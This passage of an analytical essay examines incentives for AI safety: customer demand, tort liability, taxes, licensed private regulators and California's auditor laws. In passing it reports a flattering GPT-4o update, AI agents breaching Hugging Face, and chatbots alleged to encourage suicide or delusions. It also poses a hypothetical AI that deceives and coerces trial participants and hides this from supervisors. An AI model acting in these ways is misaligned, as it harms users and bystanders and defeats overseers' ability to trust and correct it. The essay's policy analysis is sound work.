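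People who buy shares in a public offering can also sue for damages under the US Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus was materially misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. That encourages companies to be candid, and it helps explain why Anthropic's risk section is so long. However, the law compensates investors for being misled, so a company that accurately describes a danger and then does little about it may be fairly well protected.

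Shareholders can sue a company's directors on its behalf for ignoring a serious risk. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge allowed a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to monitor aircraft safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Directors at other companies may still have noticed the case.

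### Would customers pay the missing $60 million?

In the earlier example, a developer needs another $60 million in revenue before it will buy a $100 million safety measure. That isn't much for a large developer. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a 0.4% price rise over those six months would have raised the $60 million if no customers had left. Thirty-five banks each paying an extra $1.7 million for the safer vendor would also be enough.

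Customers have reason to pay for safety if they would suffer some of the harm themselves. If $3 billion of the $10 billion harm would fall on customers without compensation, the two-percentage-point cut in its probability saves them $60 million on average, and well-informed customers should be willing to pay that much. But a developer that sells through other businesses may not collect the full value, as in Tsoy's supply-chain model.

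When an AI system harms people other than the customer who bought it, the customer has a reason to pay for safety only to the extent that those people can cause it trouble. A bank whose chatbot leaks account holders' details will face complaints and lawsuits, so it has a reason to pay for better protection. But it has hardly any reason to pay to stop a stranger from using the same developer's model to make a fake sexual image.

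A catastrophe would hurt the bank too, but the bank's own purchase would barely change the odds of one, just as buying a single loaf from Miller's bakery would barely change how much noise the bakery makes.

Some safety work protects both customers and other people. An agent that reliably stays within its permissions is less likely to delete a customer's files or break into a stranger's computers. Customers might pay for this reliability to protect themselves, and strangers would benefit too. But customers are unlikely to pay for a safeguard that only stops a model from helping to design a weapon.

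### When users prefer the less safe model

Customers sometimes prefer a model that behaves worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Users in the trial before launch had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

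OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update after public complaints, which is some evidence that customer pressure works. But the flattery was crude enough that people shared examples and laughed at them, and OpenAI might have kept a subtler version. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying subscribers. Those users may have valued GPT-4o's warmth or writing more than its flattery, but its history of flattery did not put them off.

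Defenders of the market view reply that businesses differ from consumers. A company loses money if a model praises a faulty budget, and its staff can often check the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument is plausible for mistakes that show up in a company's own results, but less convincing where the company benefits from a model's bad behaviour, as a retailer might from a chatbot that pressures shoppers into buying.

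The two groups also overlap. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic, individual users "seed adoption" in their workplaces. If employees choose the model their workplace uses, the choice may partly reflect their taste for agreeable answers.

### Anthropic's growth as evidence

Anthropic has promoted itself as the safety-minded developer since its founding, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on a year earlier. Selling a good coding tool to companies with large budgets could explain that growth, even if none of them paid for safety. Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead to the success of Claude Code, its coding assistant, and notes that Anthropic concentrated on businesses while OpenAI built for the mass market.

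The third quarter of 2026 provides a rough test of whether customers will pay for safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave buyers who put safety first a good reason to switch away from OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue still grew by nearly 50% that quarter. Anthropic's grew by 45%, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He attributes this mainly to the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with rivals', and he expects growth to recover because its newest model is better.

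The test has weaknesses. Large companies can take more than a few months to change suppliers, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the breach. The victim was also an outsider, so OpenAI's own customers may have felt they had lost nothing.

A developer could get better evidence by offering the same model at two prices, with extra monitoring and a stronger warranty at the higher price. If many businesses chose the more expensive version, the developer would learn roughly how much they will pay to protect themselves, but not how much they would pay to protect others.

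## The case for making developers pay for harm

Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, but tort law lets injured strangers sue a developer for damages even if they have no contract with it. Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that tort law should be the main way to govern advanced AI. He was answering three writers who see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules.

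Weil favors liability mainly because it grows with risk. A developer whose models rarely hurt anyone would pay little, and one that takes large risks with other people would expect large bills, without an official having to decide in advance which models are dangerous. Developers would also choose their own precautions. They might test for longer, delay a release or pay for research into new safeguards. Regulators can require companies to adopt a known safeguard but can hardly require them to discover a new one. Regulators also know less about the models than developers do, so Weil expects some of their rules to be too strict and others too lax.

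Weil contrasts AI with climate change. A government can tax carbon dioxide because the damage from each tonne is fairly clear, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, the risk a company adds is hard to estimate beforehand, but he expects many of the harms to be traceable to one system and the companies behind it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and he would put frontier AI development in the same category.

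A court that applies negligence has to decide what reasonable care required. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant should have taken a precaution if

cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm

The $100 million measure in the earlier example cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 3% to 1%. This reduces the expected harm by $200 million, so reasonable care includes buying the measure. Suppose that victims recover in full whenever the law entitles them to, and that courts can tell which accidents the measure would have prevented.

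| Developer's expected cost | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| If it buys the measure | $100 million (the measure) | $200 million (the measure, plus $100 million in damages) |
| If it doesn't | $200 million in damages | $300 million in damages |
| Saving from buying | $100 million | $100 million |

The developer buys the measure under either rule, but the rules differ in who bears the remaining 1% risk of an accident. Under negligence, the victims bear it because the developer took reasonable care.

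The liability rule affects whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the release would earn it $150 million before the costs in the table. Under negligence it would expect to make $50 million and release the model, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $50 million and hold the model back. A court applying negligence would rarely ask whether the release itself was reasonable. Weil compares this to a case where a driver hits somebody with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

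The two rules also differ when only the developer's own engineers have thought of the measure. A victim can then hardly prove that reasonable care required it, so under negligence the developer saves $100 million by not adopting it. Under strict liability, an accident costs the developer the same whether or not the court knows about the measure, so the measure is still worth buying. Weil therefore thinks that only strict liability would push developers beyond established practice.

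Critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. They have a point when a model brings benefits that its developer can't charge for. If the release also gave the public $100 million of such benefits, society would be $50 million better off, but strict liability would still stop the release. Weil would subsidise these benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, and keep the developer liable for the harm. The government would then have to decide which models deserve the money, a task much like the one he thinks regulators would do badly.

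### A developer with only $3 billion

So far we have assumed that the developer can pay whatever a court awards. Suppose instead that it has $3 billion in assets and no insurance. It would lose at most $3 billion in the accident, and the victims would go without the other $7 billion. The measure is now worth only 2% of $3 billion, or $60 million, to the developer. Because the measure costs $100 million, the developer refuses it again, even though it is legally liable for all the harm. It would need at least $5 billion in assets for the measure to be worth buying. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this judgment-proof problem in 1986.

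The developer also makes a worse decision about whether to release. Without the measure, it expects to lose 3% of $3 billion, or $90 million, so a release that earns $150 million looks profitable even though the expected harm to society is $300 million.

The largest developers are much richer than this. Anthropic could probably pay $10 billion from the proceeds of its listing, but it has promised far more to its computing suppliers, who could claim alongside the victims in a bankruptcy. Victims may also have to work out which part of a corporate group holds the money. When West Virginia sued OpenAI in October 2026, it named eight OpenAI entities, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

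No developer could pay for a true catastrophe. Weil points out that once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it loses nothing more if the harm gets worse. He therefore criticised Anthropic in 2024 for telling California lawmakers that it preferred holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules beforehand. After a disaster on that scale, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

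A legal cap on damages can create the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) suggests that a similar limit could encourage AI developers to document their safety work thoroughly and have it certified. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, because it removes the incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. In the example, a $3 billion cap has the same effect as $3 billion in assets. The cap would reduce safety unless the certificate required the measure anyway.

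### Charging for near misses

Weil would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make developers pay for catastrophes that could have happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages.

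These figures leave out how likely the accident was. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, a developer deciding whether to release the system would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk. To charge for all of the risk, the court has to divide by the chance of the accident:

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × size of loss) ÷ chance of a compensable accident

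A compensable accident is one small enough for the developer to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the chance of a compensable accident is 1 in 100, the damages for that accident would have to be $100 billion to cover that expected harm.

Probably nobody could collect this much. It is more than Anthropic raised at its listing or BP paid after Deepwater Horizon. Meta settled over children's safety for $18 billion in August 2026, as Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). American tobacco companies did agree in 1998 to pay the states about $206 billion, but several companies shared the cost and had 25 years to pay. One of the richest AI developers might be able to pay $100 billion in instalments, if the award didn't scare off the investors it needed.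 A developer that could pay only $20 billion would expect to pay $200 million for its $1 billion of risk, or a fifth of the harm, as in the original example.

Weil accepts that his scheme depends on "warning shots" being much more common than catastrophes. He uses the term for compensable accidents that reveal a larger danger. The table keeps the loss at $10 trillion.

| Compensable accidents per catastrophe | Damages needed for each | Share of the risk charged to a developer that can pay $20 billion |
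|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | All of it |
| 100 | $100 billion | 20% |
| 10 | $1 trillion | 2% |

The scheme would therefore do least about an AI system that behaved well until it could cause great harm, since such a system might give no warning. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In his summary of the proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil replies that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

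Current American law is far from this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times. He thinks legislation is the more likely route, partly because legislators can announce the rule before the first accident, but the constitutional limit could still apply.

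The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a good reply to regulators, who have to make their estimate before the system fails. It is less reassuring to a defendant, because a jury that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would award $1 trillion.

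### The lawsuits over chatbots

The cases now in court mostly concern much smaller harms. One tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States, according to *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* by FIRE, a free-speech organisation. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it out without testing the effects of its flattery. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits that families and users filed in October. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and in the other two the plaintiffs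 say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The claims in all these suits are unproven.

A central question is whether a chatbot is a product. Sellers of defective products can face strict liability, while people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. FIRE cites the case of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia that wrongly described a mushroom as safe, and who lost their lawsuit against the publisher.

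In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before his suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. That dispute could reach the Supreme Court, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026). Character.AI later settled, as Stan notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), so no appeals court will rule on either point in this case.

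OpenAI is also contesting a Florida suit brought by victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families. It argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026). Another federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue in April, but the argument he rejected concerned a parallel case in state court, so his ruling has little bearing on whether a chatbot is a product.

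The plaintiffs have an encouraging precedent in social media. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding enough evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a young user regardless of what people posted there. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will also distinguish a product's design from its content. That may be harder to do with a chatbot, because its design produces the content.

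Even a ruling that chatbots are products would give Weil only part of what he wants. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a product was badly designed must show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil favors the strict liability rule that applies to using dynamite or keeping tigers, which does not require this proof.

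State governments have sued too, and some want more than money. Eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of making false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal. Such an order would stop the developer from choosing its own precautions, and Weil sees that freedom as the main attraction of liability.

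Of these cases, California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face is the closest to Weil's near miss. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly testing experimental technology without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem all the main AI laboratories face.

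### How a voluntary standard reaches the courtroom

No American statute lists everything a careful AI developer should do, so lawyers in a negligence case have to look elsewhere for evidence of what care requires. A plaintiff might call an expert to testify that careful developers follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The jury may then treat the defendant's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in this way.

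A developer can cite its compliance with the standard in its defence, but following common practice doesn't always protect a company. In 1932 an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. A legislature could give developers more certainty by protecting companies that pass an approved audit.

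A company's own rules can serve as evidence too. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, say that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days before she died. Their lawyers cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behavior. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the Spec firmly forbids reproducing copyrighted text but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the guardrail Wan needed.

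### New law in Europe and bills in Congress

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products first put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, but not information by itself. Victims need not prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm.

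Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position. A developer can also usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence brings back some of the weakness of negligence, because it gives developers less reason to look for dangers that science doesn't yet understand.

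The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but abandoned it in 2025. The directive would have helped people suing under national negligence rules by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. Victims whose losses fall outside the product directive still depend on those national rules.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish certain information about those models. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said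 in October that the states suing OpenAI would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation.

### Proof, delay and disclosure

Victims may struggle to prove that a model caused their harm. Developers argue that it is hard to tell why a language model gave a particular answer, let alone trace the answer to one design flaw. Agents make the problem worse. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates further agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer sold a general tool, so both can say they never chose the copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of the human choices behind it.

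The chatbot cases are easier to prove in one way, because saved conversations record what the model wrote, but they can't show what the user would have done without it. Liability can still work without perfect proof. In the example, it works if a developer that can pay expects to bear at least half of the harm.

Courts are also slow. In November 2025, lawyers asked for the ChatGPT cases to be brought together, and the judge agreed in February. Ten days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue, from its consumer app. Weil answers that companies respond to the liability they expect, so legislators can influence them early by settling the rules before an accident. That should work on a company that expects to be in business when the judgment arrives, but a start-up that will either dominate its market or fail within two years has less to fear from a verdict five years away.

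Developers of open-weight models publish the files that anyone needs to run and alter them, and they can't recall a dangerous model. Some of these developers are small, and others are in countries that may not enforce an American judgment. Weil suggests treaties to address enforcement abroad, though he doubts they are feasible. He thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of its model, but he sees no plausible claim if the release merely helped rivals catch up and made everyone hurry. He suggests some direct regulation of open models to address that problem.

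Fear of lawsuits may also make companies more secretive. The states suing OpenAI cite its admissions about the Hugging Face breach, so another company might investigate or publish less. American rules of evidence stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but they generally don't give a published report the same protection. Kierans and colleagues reply that good records help careful companies prove their care. Strict liability should also reduce the secrecy somewhat, because plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. Weil's punitive damages could make companies more secretive again, because an internal estimate of catastrophic risk would be very useful to plaintiffs.

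If developers face broad liability for advice that later leads to harm, FIRE expects them to stop their models from answering useful questions, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom.

### Setting the price in advance

A developer would pay a tax before any harm occurs, so it couldn't escape the tax by going bankrupt later. If the government taxed each release according to its expected harm, the developer in the example would owe $300 million without the measure and $100 million with it. It would buy the measure to save $200 million, even with only $3 billion in assets, and nobody would have to prove causation. However, the tax office would need to know that the measure cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 1%. No one can determine this reliably, which is why Weil thinks a tax suits carbon better than AI.

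A government would probably tax something easier to measure, such as the computing used in training. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A computing tax would encourage developers to train less, but they would owe the same amount whether or not they bought a safety measure, so it wouldn't encourage them to train more carefully. Rebates for proven safeguards would help, though officials would then be choosing the precautions again.

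With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of computing for large training runs and lets developers trade their shares. Suppose two developers hold 50 permits each and both want to use 60. If the extra computing is worth $5 million per permit to the first developer and $2 million to the second, the first will buy ten permits from the second at a price between those amounts. The total stays at 100, and the extra computing goes to the developer that values it more.

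A tax fixes the price and leaves the total quantity uncertain, while permits do the reverse. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that fixing the quantity is better when harm rises steeply beyond some point. This favours permits if AI becomes much more dangerous at a particular scale, but nobody knows what that scale is. Better training methods also let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so the government would have to keep reducing the number of permits to hold the risk steady.

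## The case for licensed private regulators that compete

Officials need to know how well each precaution works before they can tax a developer for the risk it creates or write detailed safety rules for it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who has since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, doubt that governments can learn this as fast as AI changes. Their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes that governments decide only what results regulation should achieve. Companies would have to hire a private regulator, and these regulators would compete to find ways of achieving those results.

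Clark and Hadfield also treat controlling AI as a design problem, and they think it attracts too little money and talent because it isn't profitable. An engineer who is good at finding dangerous faults in models can earn a salary at an AI company, but she would struggle to start a business doing it while nobody has to buy the service. A legal duty to buy it would give her customers and give investors a reason to fund her.

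*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) also makes an argument about democracy. Legislators who lack technical knowledge often leave the details to private standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark accept this where everyone wants the same outcome. Nobody needed to vote, for example, on the standards a private institute drew up in 1836 to stop steam boilers from exploding. But people disagree about what counts as bias when an AI system screens job applicants, and Hadfield and Clark don't want committees made up mostly of industry engineers to decide.

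### How a regulatory market works

The government first sets an outcome, either a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits, then apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the market must sign a contract with a licensed regulator, pay its fees and follow its requirements. The regulator can demand data, impose fines or supply software that changes how the company's system behaves, so it has more power than an ordinary certifier.

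A company that finds its regulator slow or expensive can move to another, so regulators compete on cost and method. They aren't supposed to compete on the outcome, because all of them must achieve the same one to keep their licences. The government audits their results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Clark and Hadfield work through the example of commercial drones steered by AI. An attacker can fool such a system by slightly changing its visual input. In a well-known demonstration, researchers made tiny changes to a picture of a panda, and an image-recognition model classified it as a gibbon with near certainty.

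Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government allows one successful attack per 10,000 flights.

- Regulator A trains its clients' models on known attacks. It charges $200,000 a year, and the added checks make deliveries 10% slower.
- Regulator B uses mathematical proofs that small changes can't fool the model. It charges $250,000 and makes deliveries 3% slower.
- Regulator C charges $50,000 and does little testing. Its clients suffer one successful attack per 2,000 flights.

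A busy delivery company would probably choose B over A, which puts pressure on A to find a faster method. C is the cheapest, but it should lose its licence.

Clark and Hadfield add some rules to keep the market working. A regulator would hand over a client's test results when the client leaves, to make switching easy, and the government could cap each regulator's share of the market. A regulator could also keep a secret set of test attacks so that clients couldn't prepare for them. If cities did the licensing, San Francisco could accept a regulator that Los Angeles had approved.

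### Paying regulators to look hard

Regulator C is easy to catch because successful attacks on drones leave a record. But if the government can't tell a thorough regulator from a lazy one, the lazy one will tend to win because its costs are lower. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could pay regulators in this situation.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. A good regulator detects 60% of unsafe companies in the main example but loses 1 unit of money, because its fees don't cover the investment. A weak regulator detects nothing and breaks even. The companies see which kind of regulator they have and then race in pairs to develop a new AI capability. Each company's strategy is to be safe always, never, or only when its regulator is good.

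A safe company earns 100 units if it wins, and safety costs it 1 unit. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast, so it earns at 1.5 times the rate if it wins, but it has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves it a one in three chance of beating a safe rival.

| Company's choice | Payoff with a weak regulator | Payoff with a good regulator |
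|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 60 | 44 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 30 | 25 |

For example, an unsafe company with a weak regulator and a safe rival earns 40% of 150, or 60. With a good regulator, it escapes detection 40% of the time, which is worth 24 on average. The other 60% of the time it has a one in three chance of winning 100, which is worth 20. (The formula printed for this case leaves out the speed advantage, but the thresholds that Bova and colleagues give for safe behaviour require it.)

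Under a weak regulator, each company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 49. Under a good regulator, each does better by being safe, so the companies would be safe if the regulators invested. But the regulators lose money by investing.

Paying every regulator the same amount doesn't help, since the weak one would still be 1 unit better off. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators earn the following:

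| What the companies do | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: weak regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: weak regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Once the regulator gets good at this, its companies behave safely and it has nobody left to catch. It then loses 1 unit and stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty has the same flaw. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the published version of the model, finds that spending more on bounties doesn't reduce the risk, and that mixing them with vigilant payments only weakens the vigilant payments.

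Vigilant payments reward a regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for detecting it. In the bottom row of the table, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 units and makes a small profit, while the weak one has to give the money back. The payment only needs to be larger than the 1 unit that good testing loses. If weak regulators sometimes caught unsafe companies too, the condition would be

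payment > (weak regulator's profit − good regulator's profit) ÷ (1 − weak regulator's detection rate²)

where both profits are before any payment from the government.

Bova and colleagues simulate regulators and companies that copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something at random, rather than working all this out in advance. Bounties hardly changed anyone's behaviour. Vigilant payments led many regulators to invest, but not all. This is partly because, when companies are always safe, a weak regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2 (top row of the table). Regulators then become complacent, and some companies go back to cutting corners.

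### The cost in overregulation

Vigilant payments can also slow down companies whose work isn't very risky. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 60%. Two unsafe companies would then earn 60 each, more than the 49 they would earn by being safe, and in the model speed is better for society. The companies still choose speed if regulators detect 60% of unsafe companies, but they choose safety if regulators detect 90%. Bova and colleagues call the second outcome overregulation. In their main example, a detection rate of about 60% brings companies' choices closest to society's preference.

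Very large payments cause a similar problem. In the middle row of the table, a good regulator loses money because it must catch both companies in a race to keep its payment, which it does only 36% of the time. A payment above about 2.8 units would make good testing profitable in that case too. More regulators would invest in it, but they would also invest in markets where the risk is low.

However, this definition of overregulation depends on whose payoffs the model counts. In the basic version, society's payoff is the sum of the AI companies' payoffs, so a 20% chance of disaster matters only because the companies would lose their prize. If the disaster also hurt outsiders, slowing down could be worthwhile even if the risk were much lower. Bova and colleagues accept this and recommend more generous payments where the harm to outsiders is large.

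In the model, private regulators also balance risk and overregulation better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. But the government still has to monitor the AI companies itself, or it will never discover what a regulator missed. The model assigns regulators to companies, so it leaves out the danger that companies choose lenient ones.

### Voluntary versions

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

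Fathom, a nonprofit organisation, promotes model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies approved by the government to assess AI systems. Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026). Like Ball's proposal, early versions of the bill offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification. The bill's protection extended beyond the customer misuse covered by Ball's proposal to harm from the certified model more broadly.

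A voluntary scheme attracts developers only if they face substantial liability without it. Suppose a certificate requires the $100 million safety measure from the earlier example and protects the developer from all damages. A developer that expects to pay for a fifth of the harm faces about $60 million in expected damages without the measure (3% of $2 billion), so it won't spend $100 million to get the certificate. A developer that expects to pay for all of the harm faces $300 million, so it would. But that developer would have bought the measure even without the certificate, and the certificate leaves victims to bear the remaining $100 million of expected harm.

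Ball and Fathom could reply that courts are slow and unpredictable, and that a developer may take more care to meet a clear standard now than to avoid a verdict years later. That seems right for known precautions. But Weil wants strict liability to encourage developers to find new ones, and protection from lawsuits removes that incentive unless the certifier keeps raising its standard.

### What California enacted

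California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may audit AI. Neither law requires any developer to get an audit.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who carries out or sells such an audit in California must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Each report must list the problems found and how to fix them, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

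SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier in which the agency can designate auditors as IVOs. They must show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them, and report every year on their methods and any funding that could affect their independence. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January and that working groups will help identify safety standards.

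The legal benefit to developers shrank as the bill changed. The March 2025 version provided civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defence, which a developer would have to raise and prove. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 called it a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. A committee held the bill back in May 2025, but a revised version moved forward in January 2026, and both houses later passed it.

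Under the signed law, a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. A court can consider the audit, but the developer gets no immunity. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear.

Suppose a developer faces a $500 million lawsuit and has a 40% chance of losing, so its expected loss is $200 million. The chances in the table are invented.

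| Effect of certification or an audit | Developer's chance of losing | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 0% | $200 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 25% | $75 million |
| Relevant but not conclusive | 37% | $15 million |

If the audit and the repairs it recommends cost $50 million, immunity or a presumption would justify the expense, but the signed law wouldn't. The developer may gain less than the last row suggests, because in a negligence case it could usually have cited an independent audit without SB 813. The law might make more difference in a strict liability case, where the developer's care is normally irrelevant. An audit could also help the plaintiff if the report lists a fault that the developer didn't fix.

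Under SB 813, California will approve private assessors and can withdraw its approval, but developers don't have to hire them and have only a weak legal reason to do so. The bill therefore lacks the main mechanism of a regulatory market. A version from earlier in 2026, analysed by the California Assembly, went further on standards and would have had a commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for assessing AI.

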